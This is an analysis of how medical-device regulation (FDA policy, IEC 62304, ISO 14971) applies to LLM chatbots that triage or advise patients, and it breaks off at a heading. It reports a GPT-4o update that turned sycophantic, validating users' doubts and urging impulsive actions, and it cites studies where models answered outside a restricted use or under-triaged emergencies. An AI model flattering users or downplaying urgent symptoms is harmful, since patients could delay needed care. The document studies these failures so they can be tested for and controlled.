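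A wrapper maker that claims a narrow use has to keep its product within that use. Suppose a company sells clinicians an assistant for advice on vaccinations and screening, and tests it only on those topics. GPT-4 would have scored perfectly on that test and then directed treatment in every emergency. The company would have missed the behaviour most likely to make its product a device. FDA wrote in 2024 that manufacturers will need to demonstrate the bounds of a generative device's intended use, so the maker also needs to test questions its product should not answer. A rare answer outside the stated use is weak evidence of intent if the product has several layers of control. The evidence is much stronger if the company's own tests show the same breach every time and it releases the product anyway.

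A wrapper maker is in a worse position if it knows its users go beyond the stated purpose. The regulation has an exception for off-label use, in which doctors use an authorised device for a purpose FDA has not authorised. Under that exception, a company's knowledge of such use is not enough on its own to prove that the company intends it. But the exception applies only to devices that FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only to use by health care providers. On its face, it does not protect the maker of a wrapper that has stayed outside device regulation, or of one whose users are patients.

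This gives manufacturers a reason not to check how people use their products. Messages to a wrapper usually pass through the manufacturer's servers, so it can find out what people ask far more easily than a thermometer maker can. If the vaccination company reads its logs and finds repeated questions about chest pain, FDA could use that knowledge against it. Ignoring the logs would leave the company with less to explain, but it would also be unable to discover that the product is giving dangerous advice. The sensible course is to read the logs, and then either restrict the product or seek authorisation for the wider use.

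FDA relied on both design and known use in a dispute with WHOOP, which makes fitness trackers. WHOOP sold a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily blood pressure estimate. The company said the feature was for wellness and added disclaimers. FDA answered in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the disclaimers could not outweigh the design. It cited people who used the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers did not work.

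The letter is now a poor guide to what FDA will enforce. SGB Online's *WHOOP Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that FDA has dropped it, and in January 2026 the agency revised its wellness policy to accept some wearables that display blood pressure. The regulation on intended use has not changed, so later FDA leaders could make the same argument again.

If nobody can reliably keep a general model within a narrow purpose, regulators could instead authorise it for a broad one. Weissman and colleagues suggest a pathway for "generalized" decision support, or one that assesses the firm instead of each device. They acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess the safety and effectiveness of such a system.

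### ChatGPT Health and the wellness policy

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare four days later, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Both let users connect their medical records to a chatbot. Each company also trains the model behind its product, so these are not wrappers in the usual sense. This removes one uncertainty, because the same company controls the claims, the interface and the training.

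OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The product offers to explain test results, prepare users for appointments, interpret data from wearables and advise on diet and exercise. Its home screen displays a question about how the user is feeling. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians helped shape the product's responses, including how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. The company estimates that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week.

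The diet and exercise advice fits easily within FDA's revised policy, *General Wellness* (2026), which FDA issued the day before the launch. The policy covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. That purpose can be a general state of health, such as fitness, sleep or stress management. It can also involve a disease, if the product promotes healthy choices that are well known to help, such as a balanced diet for people with type 2 diabetes. FDA does not intend to examine whether such products are devices or whether they comply with device requirements.

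Test results are harder to fit within the policy. FDA excludes products whose interface or functions include diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance or prompts for specific clinical action. A product may suggest that a professional's opinion could help, but it may not name a disease or call the result abnormal. OpenAI gives "How's my cholesterol trending?" as a sample question. An answer that the number has fallen since last year might be acceptable. If the chatbot adds that the number is still above the level at which doctors usually consider a statin, it has given a clinical threshold and come close to treatment guidance. Most people who ask the question would want that information. FDA wrote these limits mainly for wearable sensors, and the policy does not mention chatbots, so it is unclear how strictly the limits would apply to them.

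A product outside the wellness policy is a device only if it also has a medical purpose. In Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), two student authors at Harvard argue that ChatGPT Health has one. They expect people to use it to avoid paying for a doctor's visit, and they treat the lack of guardrails against this as a deliberate design choice. That argument is too broad on its own, since it would also apply to a search engine. The home screen and the physicians' work on urgency are better evidence, because they suggest that OpenAI expects people to describe symptoms and has trained the model to respond. OpenAI can reply that encouraging someone to see a doctor supports medical care, as its announcement promises. This is plausible for general encouragement but harder to defend when the chatbot analyses a particular person's records and tells them what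 to do.

FDA has shown little interest in regulating general-purpose chatbots. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports a January 2026 interview in which Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, discussed ChatGPT and Google. He said FDA would not try to shut down something that is "simply providing information" over one inaccurate result, though it would guard against major safety concerns. At an advisory meeting on generative AI for mental health, the chairperson told FDA's outside experts that they would not focus on "broadly available generative AI tools". In September 2026, MedTech Dive described commercial chatbots as outside FDA's purview.

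None of these statements is a legal finding that ChatGPT Health is not a device. Makary was describing FDA's enforcement priorities, which the agency can change without changing any rule. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which is not policy, already suggests a stricter reading of what chatbots tell patients. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA considers an instruction to act just as directive when "talk to your doctor" is added.

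### What the experiment leaves open about newer models

OpenAI and Meta have released several generations of models since May 2024, so the percentages are out of date. It isn't clear whether they would now be higher or lower. A model that follows instructions more closely should break the rules less often. But suppliers have also trained models to handle health questions better, and OpenAI's health benchmark rewards appropriate escalation of care. In an emergency, a model with that training may be more likely to tell the user what to do, which the instruction prohibited.

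The study also can't show whether a model keeps following an instruction over a long conversation, because each chat contained only three requests. A patient may begin with a question about a vaccine, mention a headache ten messages later and then ask which tablets to take. FDA's discussion paper proposes testing for this kind of drift.

Weissman and colleagues did not count disclaimers. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that general-purpose models carry statements against clinical use while the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. People reading an answer may never see a statement in the terms of use. A warning in the answer itself is more visible, but readers still see any drug the answer names.

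Another limitation of the scoring is that a model could get a perfect result by refusing everything. Llama-3 broke the instruction about half as often as GPT-4 in emergencies, but the percentages don't show whether its other answers were useful general information or refusals. To know whether its controls work, a maker has to count both answers outside the stated purpose and refusals of questions within it. Tightening a filter will usually reduce the first error and increase the second. FDA's proposed benchmark would count both as failures.

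Such a test would also need far more than 25 answers. If a model gives 25 acceptable answers in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a maker would need about 3,000 answers without a failure, on questions that represent what users ask. The result would apply only to the version of the model tested.

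## IEC 62304 applied to a hosted model that its supplier changes

A test result for one version of a model is of little use to a manufacturer that cannot tell which version its product is running. IEC 62304 has detailed rules on this, written for ordinary software components. The standard first appeared as IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), and the consolidated edition now in use, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), incorporates a 2015 amendment. It lists tasks that a manufacturer must perform and document, but largely leaves the methods to the manufacturer. The law does not require compliance, but Kaestner explains in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* that nearly all regulators and notified bodies expect it, and that a manufacturer that departs from the standard should be able to say why.

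The clinic's messaging assistant, which sorts patients' messages into self-care, appointment or emergency, is a good test case because its main component is a hosted model.

### The assistant's safety class

The manufacturer first classifies its software by the worst injury a failure could cause, and higher classes require more tasks. Class A applies when a failure cannot injure anyone, class B when it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C when it could cause death or serious injury.

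Suppose the assistant labels the message about the hot, sore calf as self-care. The pain might come from a clot in a deep vein, which can travel to the lung and kill. The manufacturer can't argue that such mistakes are rare, because the standard requires it to assume, when choosing the class, that the software will fail. It can consider how likely the failure is to lead to harm, since most sore calves are not clots and some patients would go to hospital whatever the assistant told them. In a clinic that handles thousands of messages, however, this is unlikely to make the risk of a missed clot acceptable, so the assistant belongs in class C. Kaestner adds that a product's benefits cannot lower its class, so it doesn't help that the assistant answers on a Sunday when the clinic is closed.

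A risk control outside the software can lower the class. The 2006 text accepted only hardware controls, but since the 2015 amendment other external measures can count, including clinical procedures. Here, the obvious procedure is to have a nurse read the messages. If she reads only those labelled appointment or emergency, she never sees the calf message. If she reads them all but starts with the most urgent labels, the calf message goes to the bottom of her list. To lower the class, she would have to read every message soon after it arrives, without relying on the label, and before the patient gets a reply. The assistant could then drop to class A if the remaining risk were acceptable under ISO 14971. Otherwise, its class would depend on how serious the remaining possible injury was.

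A clinic with a nurse available to do this on a Sunday evening would have much less need for the assistant. Most such products will therefore probably stay in class C. Filters inside the product don't change the class, because the standard treats them as software that can also fail.

### The model as software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 uses the term SOUP ("software of unknown provenance") for a generally available component that was not developed for the device, or for one whose development records are inadequate. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that many open-source models are likely to count as SOUP when another company builds them into a device. It also warned that the documents needed to show compliance may not exist, or that the device's developer may not have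 them.

A hosted model fits the definition of SOUP less neatly. The standard describes software that is "already developed" and that a manufacturer incorporates into its device, but a hosted model stays on its supplier's servers and the supplier may still be changing it. Treating the model as SOUP is still the safer reading. A manufacturer could argue that it is buying a service and should control it through its purchasing procedures alone, but then the software standard would not cover the part that decides whether a calf symptom is an emergency. The model also inherits the assistant's class C unless the manufacturer can justify a lower class by showing how it has separated the model from the rest of the assistant.

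| Clause | What the manufacturer must do | Classes | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3.3 | State what the component must do and how well | B, C | Possible |
| 5.3.4 | State the hardware and software the component needs | B, C | Possible for the manufacturer's side only |
| 5.3.5 | Separate components where risk control depends on it | C | Possible |
| 7.1.3 | Evaluate the supplier's list of known defects | B, C | Usually no adequate list |
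| 8.1.2 | Record the component's name, maker and unique version | A, B, C | Possible with a dated version |
| 6.1 | Plan for upgrades, patches and obsolescence | A, B, C | Possible, but the supplier sets the dates |
| 7.4 | Analyse changes for new risks | A, B, C (some tasks B and C only) | Possible only for changes it knows about |

Clause 5.3.3 is the easiest because it concerns the manufacturer's own needs. The manufacturer might write that the model must return exactly one of the three labels, answer within ten seconds, never mention a dose, and recognise a stated share of the emergencies in a test set. Another clause requires software requirements to be unambiguous and testable, so "gives safe advice" would not be acceptable. However, the model's supplier does not promise that the model will meet any of these requirements, such as recognising a possible clot, whereas a database company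 documents what its product does with a query.

Clause 5.3.4 covers the required environment and gives processor type and memory size as examples. The manufacturer of the assistant does not choose the supplier's processors and may not know what they are. It can record the network connection, the interface version, the maximum message length and the settings it sends with each request. This probably satisfies the wording of the clause, but the supplier can still change its servers or the software that runs the model without telling anyone.

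Of the standard's requirements, a hosted model best meets segregation, under clause 5.3.5. The standard's example is running two components on different processors that share no resources, and a hosted model already runs on another company's computers. The manufacturer still has to watch how data flow between the components. If a safety check reads the model's summary of a message instead of the message itself, a bad summary defeats the check. Tools that the model can call may also undermine segregation, so the model should not be able to cancel a page to the nurse on call.

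Clause 7.1.3 relies on suppliers publishing lists of known defects for each version, as many software companies do. The manufacturer checks whether any listed defect could lead to a hazardous situation. Model suppliers publish test scores and general warnings that a model can make things up, but these don't identify which messages the model gets wrong. Because the clause covers only lists the supplier has published, a manufacturer can comply by noting that there isn't one, though this does nothing for patients. The manufacturer would do better to build its own list from failed tests and complaints, and to repeat those cases on every new version.

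Under clause 8.1.2 the manufacturer can record a dated version name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". A name that always points to the supplier's newest model does not identify a version, so a manufacturer that uses one cannot meaningfully comply. Even with a dated name, the manufacturer must trust the supplier not to change the model behind it. The manufacturer could check a file on its own computers by calculating a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, but it has no copy of a hosted model to check.

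The maintenance plan under clause 6.1 has to cover upgrades, fixes, patches and obsolescence of SOUP. When a conventional component becomes obsolete, its supplier usually stops issuing fixes but the old copy keeps working, perhaps for years, whereas a hosted model stops working on the day its supplier shuts it down. The plan therefore needs to include a replacement, or a way for the clinic to work without the model, well before that date.

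Clause 7.4 requires the manufacturer to assess whether a change introduces new causes of harm or interferes with existing risk controls. For conventional software, release notes often show which functions changed, so the manufacturer can focus its tests on those functions. No equivalent description exists for a retrained model. A change meant to make answers friendlier could also alter the labels, so each new version needs the full set of tests. If the supplier gives no notice, the manufacturer can do this analysis only after patients have started using the new version.

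### FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software

FDA's term is "off-the-shelf software", and Kaestner notes that its definition is similar to SOUP's but not identical. FDA means generally available software whose lifecycle the device manufacturer cannot claim to control completely. This definition fits a hosted model better than SOUP's does, because the component need not be finished.

FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software asks the manufacturer to identify the component and its version, explain what it does, show by testing that it works in the device, consider its known faults, and describe how the manufacturer will keep track of it. These requests largely match the duties in IEC 62304. For devices that could seriously hurt someone, FDA also recommends that the manufacturer audit the developer's methods and have a plan in case the developer ends support. If no audit is possible and the remaining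 risk is still high, FDA warns that the component may not be appropriate for the device. A small company is unlikely to get permission to audit OpenAI or Google, though it may be able to get some documents from them.

A separate FDA documentation level determines how much of this a manufacturer sends to FDA. Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023) explains that FDA replaced its three-level scheme with two documentation levels, and that the same guidance supports using IEC 62304. The higher level applies where a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury, and FDA assesses that risk before taking any risk controls into account. The nurse's review of every message could therefore lower the assistant's IEC class without lowering its FDA documentation level.

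### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

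OpenAI thinks the sycophancy came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It did not announce the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

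All this concerned ChatGPT, the product that people use directly. Developers reach OpenAI's models through a separate interface, where they can request a dated version that should not change. A wrapper using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o should not have been affected that week. But OpenAI also offered developers an undated version, "chatgpt-4o-latest", that changed along with the one in ChatGPT. Suppose the messaging assistant had used this version and received the update on the same days.

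The assistant's configuration record would have been identical on 23 April and 26 April, because the model's name had not changed. The manufacturer would have had no reason to do a risk analysis, because nobody had told it about a change. A list of known defects would not have helped over the weekend either, because OpenAI did not publish its detailed account until 2 May, several days after it had withdrawn the faulty version. OpenAI admits that its release notes said too little about the changes. Its emergency fix might not have reached the assistant, because the fix was in ChatGPT's system prompt and a wrapper supplies its own. In that case, the assistant would have had to wait for the full restoration.

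Whether any patient would have been harmed depends on how they worded their message. If someone reports a hot, sore calf and adds "I'm sure I just pulled it at the gym and I don't want to waste anyone's time", a sycophantic model might well agree and label the message self-care. A message that only reports the symptoms and asks what to do gives the model little to agree with. The output filter would let the wrong label through because self-care is one of the three permitted labels. A separate rule that sent possible clots to a nurse could have caught the error.

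Under clause 5.3.3, the manufacturer could also have required in advance that a patient's own reassuring guess must not lower the urgency of the label, and tested this with pairs of messages that differ only in that guess. It would not have needed to know how OpenAI trains its models, but it would have had to anticipate the problem. OpenAI itself had no release test for sycophancy, even though it had discussed the risk internally. It did test answers to high-stakes questions, including ones about health, but those tests did not prevent the problem, so a supplier's health tests cannot replace the manufacturer's own.

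OpenAI has since said that it will announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. If it does so consistently, manufacturers will have something closer to the defect list that clause 7.1.3 relies on, at least for undated versions.

### Notice before a version disappears

A dated version protects a wrapper from this kind of update only until the supplier retires it. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave developers 92 days' notice that it would shut down the two remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4.1 and the smaller models in both families, on 14 January 2027. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it does not explain the shorter period. It did give the full six months' notice for its first GPT-5 models, which it scheduled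 for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

The recommended replacement for GPT-4o is a GPT-6 model. The assistant's manufacturer has about three months to replace the most important component of a class C device. It must repeat its tests, redo the risk analysis, revise the system prompt if the new model follows it differently, and possibly submit the change for review. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. If the switch needed a new clearance and FDA had not authorised it in advance, the review alone could take the whole notice period.

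A manufacturer that had fine-tuned GPT-4o, by training it further on the clinic's own triage decisions, would have a harder problem. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the underlying model, and its self-service customers can't start new fine-tuning after 6 January 2027. OpenAI also scheduled its testing tool, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026, so a manufacturer that kept its tests there had to move them while looking for a new model. The standard partly covers this, since it also requires manufacturers of class B and C software to control the tools that could affect that software.

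Consumer products change with even less warning. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave it available to developers for the time being. Models can also change for developers who use an undated version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 10 February 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the developer interface, that altered the style and quality of its responses.

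OpenAI emails customers who use a model that it is about to retire, and software can look up a model's shutdown date automatically. In some cases OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after that date. A manufacturer of a class C device should ask about this option before it chooses a model, because it will have little bargaining power once the retirement notice arrives.

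### Passing a test when the answer varies

The manufacturer has to test again whenever the model's version changes. According to Kaestner, clause 5.7.1 requires tests with "input stimuli, expected outcomes, pass/fail criteria and procedures" that cover every software requirement. One run of each test is often enough for conventional software, because the same input gives the same result, but a language model can give different answers to the same input even when its version is fixed.

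A single run is therefore weak evidence, because a model that labels the message correctly 90% of the time will pass a single-run test nine times out of ten. The alternative is to send the same message repeatedly and require a minimum number of correct labels. In the table below, the message passes if at least 48 of 50 runs are correct. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent.

| How often the model labels the message correctly | Chance of passing one run | Chance of passing with at least 48 of 50 |
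|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% |

The repeated test almost always rejects a model that is right 80% of the time, and it still accepts one that is right 99% of the time. It is less reliable for a model that is right 95% of the time, which passes about half the time. More runs would help but would cost more.

Nothing in IEC 62304 rules out a criterion of this kind, since "at least 48 of 50" is a clear condition for passing. But the requirement has to match the criterion. If the manufacturer has written that the software shall label every possible clot as an emergency, even one wrong answer in 50 is a defect. Kaestner explains that a manufacturer may release software with known defects if they do not contribute to hazardous situations, but this one clearly does. The requirement should therefore state a rate. The standard does not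 specify one, and the manufacturer has to justify its choice in the risk analysis. It should decide what rate is safe enough before considering the rate its model happens to achieve.

Fifty runs of one message show how consistently the model handles that patient's wording, but not how it handles a patient who calls the same symptom "a burning lump behind my knee". The manufacturer needs many different messages and several runs of each, and more still if it wants to find rare failures. It should also check the results for each message, because an overall score of 99% could mean that the model occasionally fails on any message or that it gets one message in a hundred wrong every time. In the second case, the manufacturer has found a specific fault that it may be able to fix.

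The assistant's drafted reply is harder to test than its label because many wordings would be acceptable. Ordinary code can check for a dose or a missing emergency number. To check whether the reply contradicts the label, the manufacturer would probably need human reviewers or a second language model. A second model makes large tests affordable, but its output can also vary between runs, and its supplier can change or retire it.

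### Ways to limit the effect of changes

Pinning, which means asking for one dated version in every request, is the easiest protection and should be the minimum for any wrapper that is a medical device. In OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025), the consultant Oliver Eidel recommends it and considers it very unlikely that a supplier would alter a dated version. He suggests that a version's retirement might become a problem "in, say, 2 years or so", but one of his two example versions, the first GPT-5, was due to shut down 13 months after he published the article.

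Auditors at notified bodies disagree on whether pinning is enough. A senior person at one of them told OpenRegulatory informally that devices could not use outside model services, because the supplier might change the model, shorten its answers when demand was high, or end the contract. By March 2026, other auditors had told Eidel that a hosted model was acceptable and comparable to any other software library, particularly with thorough logging and monitoring. Others still insisted that the manufacturer control the whole development lifecycle. These opinions are anonymous, and the person reporting them strongly favours accepting hosted models, so they aren't good evidence of how common each view is. They do suggest that approval may depend partly on which auditor a company gets.

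A manufacturer can detect unannounced changes to the model with nightly regression tests, which send it the same set of messages each time and compare the results with earlier ones. These tests can also produce many false alarms. Suppose the set contains 100 messages, the model answers each correctly 99% of the time, and a message fails if fewer than 48 of 50 runs are correct. At least one message will then fail on about three nights in four, even if the model has not changed. The manufacturer could repeat the 50 runs for any message that fails and raise the alarm only if it fails again, which would cut false alarms to about one night in 50. This procedure would nearly always detect a large fall in accuracy, but if accuracy on one message fell from 99% to 95%, it would miss the change about four nights in five.

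Even a reliable alarm comes after some patients have used the changed model. The manufacturer must decide in advance how to respond, and someone must be available to act. For the messaging assistant, the simplest response is to stop using the model and send every message to the nurse on call until the manufacturer has investigated. That works for a small clinic on a quiet night, but a hospital group with thousands of messages a day would need a better fallback.

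Self-hosting an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, solves the version problem more completely. The manufacturer can record a checksum and keep the same files until it is ready to upgrade. The model is still SOUP, however, and its training records may still be missing. OpenRegulatory also points out that self-hosted models tend to perform worse than the best commercial ones, and that a small company is unlikely to keep its servers running as reliably as a large supplier. If the self-hosted model misses more clots, its stability does not make it safer than a better model whose version changes under supervision. A manufacturer can compare the two for its own product by running both on the same test messages, and the difference may be small for a task as narrow as choosing one of three labels.

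The last protection is a deterministic safety rule, ordinary code that gives the same result every time and does not depend on the model. The assistant could scan each incoming message for combinations such as "calf" with "hot" or "swollen" and send any match to the nurse, whatever label the model assigns. The rule should be able to raise a message's urgency but not lower it. It would have worked the same way throughout the GPT-4o episode, and the manufacturer can verify it by conventional methods.

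The rule handles free text poorly. It will miss "my lower leg is on fire" unless somebody thought of that wording, and it will forward to the nurse a message about a hot day and a calf born on a farm. A more dependable design would ask every patient a few fixed questions, such as whether one leg is swollen or whether they are short of breath, and apply the rule to the answers. This loses some of the convenience of a chatbot, but is probably worth it for the most dangerous conditions. The rule would not normally lower the assistant's class because it is part of the same software. A manufacturer might get credit for the rule by building it as an independent system and showing that a failure in one system would not affect the other.

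### The unfinished second edition

IEC has not yet published a second edition of IEC 62304. Johner Institute, a consultancy that follows the work, reported in July 2026 that the drafting group had received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was about to circulate another. The institute does not expect a final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029. An earlier attempt was withdrawn around the start of 2022.

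NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that extended the standard to health software, including AI, and replaced classes A, B and C with two levels. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II to classes B and C. If the final edition keeps these levels, a nurse's review that moved the messaging assistant from class C to class B would leave it in level II, although Johner Institute reports discussion of letting manufacturers keep the distinction between B and C within that level.

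The revision seems likely to add guidance on AI but no new obligations, because IntuitionLabs reports that the July 2026 working draft puts this guidance in an informative annex. A separate draft standard, IEC 63450, covers testing of medical devices that use AI or machine learning. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists it as open for public comment in Germany until 24 September 2026. For now, a manufacturer has to apply the existing SOUP clauses to hosted models and persuade its auditor or FDA that the result is adequate.

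## ISO 14971 applied to a chatbot that advises patients where to seek care

IEC 62304 leaves the manufacturer to justify how often the messaging assistant may mislabel an emergency. ISO 14971, the risk management standard, provides a method for this but sets no acceptable rate. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The manufacturer's top management must set the policy for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

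### From hazard to harm

The analysis starts with hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as a wrong urgency label from the assistant. The label hurts nobody by itself, so the manufacturer next works out a sequence of events that could expose someone to it. For example, a patient with a clot in her calf writes that her calf is sore and hot. The model labels the message self-care, the filter lets the label through, and she reads the reply and decides to rest. She is now in a hazardous situation, the standard's term for circumstances that expose people to a hazard. Harm would occur if the clot travelled to her lung, which may never happen.

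To estimate the risk, manufacturers usually calculate the probability of harm by multiplying two probabilities. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The split is useful because the two require different evidence. Engineers can test much of what determines P1, but P2 depends on the disease and how long treatment can wait. The manufacturer rates severity separately, since the same delay might mean another week of pain for one patient and death for another.

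If the risk is too high under the manufacturer's own criteria, it adds risk controls in a fixed order of preference:

1. Safe design removes the hazard or makes it less likely. The assistant could have no self-care label, for instance.
2. Protective measures stop a hazard from reaching the patient. A rule in ordinary code could send possible clots to a nurse.
3. Information for users, such as a warning or training, comes last because it works only if people act on it.

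The manufacturer then checks that the controls work and have not created new risks, and evaluates the remaining (residual) risk. If it can't practicably reduce an unacceptable risk further, it may still argue that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer collects complaints and other evidence, and reopens the analysis if they reveal a new hazard or a bad estimate.

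### The test of ChatGPT Health

P1 depends heavily on how often a model under-triages, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, measured this for OpenAI's consumer product on 9–11 January 2026, days after its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They presented each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

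In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care. These 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. The study is good evidence of a weakness in illnesses whose urgency depends on how they are developing, but it does not reliably show how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

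OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson said the product is meant for ongoing conversations with follow-up questions, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* The test prompt had told it to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they asked for a single-letter reply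 to the same rewritten messages.

All the free-text errors were recommendations to get care that day, which the scoring put in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe. The 50% is therefore partly due to the difficulty of fitting a conditional answer into one of four categories.

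The messaging assistant must also put every message into one of three categories. In an earlier experiment by the same team, having to choose from fixed options caused errors. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma case in all 25 free-text answers, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A manufacturer therefore can't take an error rate from a study that used a different output format, and its risk analysis should list the format as a possible cause of wrong labels.

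### What people do with the advice

Even a model that triages well can fail when a patient uses it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Participants read a medical scenario as if it were happening to them and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each of the ten scenarios. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they chose, mostly search engines and health websites.

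When given the scenarios directly, the models chose the right level 56.3% of the time on average and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models chose the right level less than 44.2% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level, and worse at naming conditions.

Users and models both contributed to the failures. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

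The sequence of events in a risk file therefore needs to include the human steps before and after the model's answer. A test that feeds complete vignettes to the model skips these steps. Simulated patients don't solve this problem, because when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated patients got better results than real people and only weakly predicted real people's results.

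The study has limits as evidence about current products because its participants were not ill and its models are more than two and a half years old. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since corrected some of the problems. Newer models might ask better questions, which would help with incomplete messages, but the evidence so far is not encouraging.

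### Results for newer models

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on messages that reveal a patient's symptoms in stages. Even with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked for more information only 33.5% of the time when that was the right response. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 15.7% of the cases that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 19.6%. With the instruction, those rates fell to 9.8% and 13.7%.

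The same instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's misses from 8 to 12 of the 51 urgent messages, and also gave it the best overall score of the 11 models. The four extra misses could be due to chance. But a manufacturer that chose by overall score would have picked a model that missed more than twice as many urgent messages as GPT-5.5.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 10,030 cases from emergency department records. A tool that prompts a language model to triage patients rated 13.1% of all cases too low, and 67.1% of those in the most urgent category. Nearly all the errors in that category were by only one level on a five-level scale, so many of those cases might still have counted as emergencies under the assistant's three labels. Another tool, with added triage rules, rated 29.8% of the large set too low, even though it gave the same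 urgency level every time in 20 repeated runs.

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) found no overall improvement across 22 OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2. When the models were wrong, they mostly recommended more care than necessary. Asking a model ten times and taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, but a manufacturer would be unwise to copy this method. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so missing more of them would barely lower the measured accuracy.

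| Models tested | Approximate age in December 2026 | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Over half a year | Missed 10–20% of 51 urgent messages |
| Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 9–12 months | Under-triaged 17–50% of responses to four emergency vignettes, depending on format |
| GPT-5 mini, in ChatGPT Health | 16 months | Under-triaged 52% of responses to four emergency vignettes |
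| GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Over 2½ years | Chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases when tested alone |

The table includes no models from the GPT-6 generation, so a manufacturer switching to GPT-6 would have to measure the model's error rate itself.

### A risk estimate for the messaging assistant
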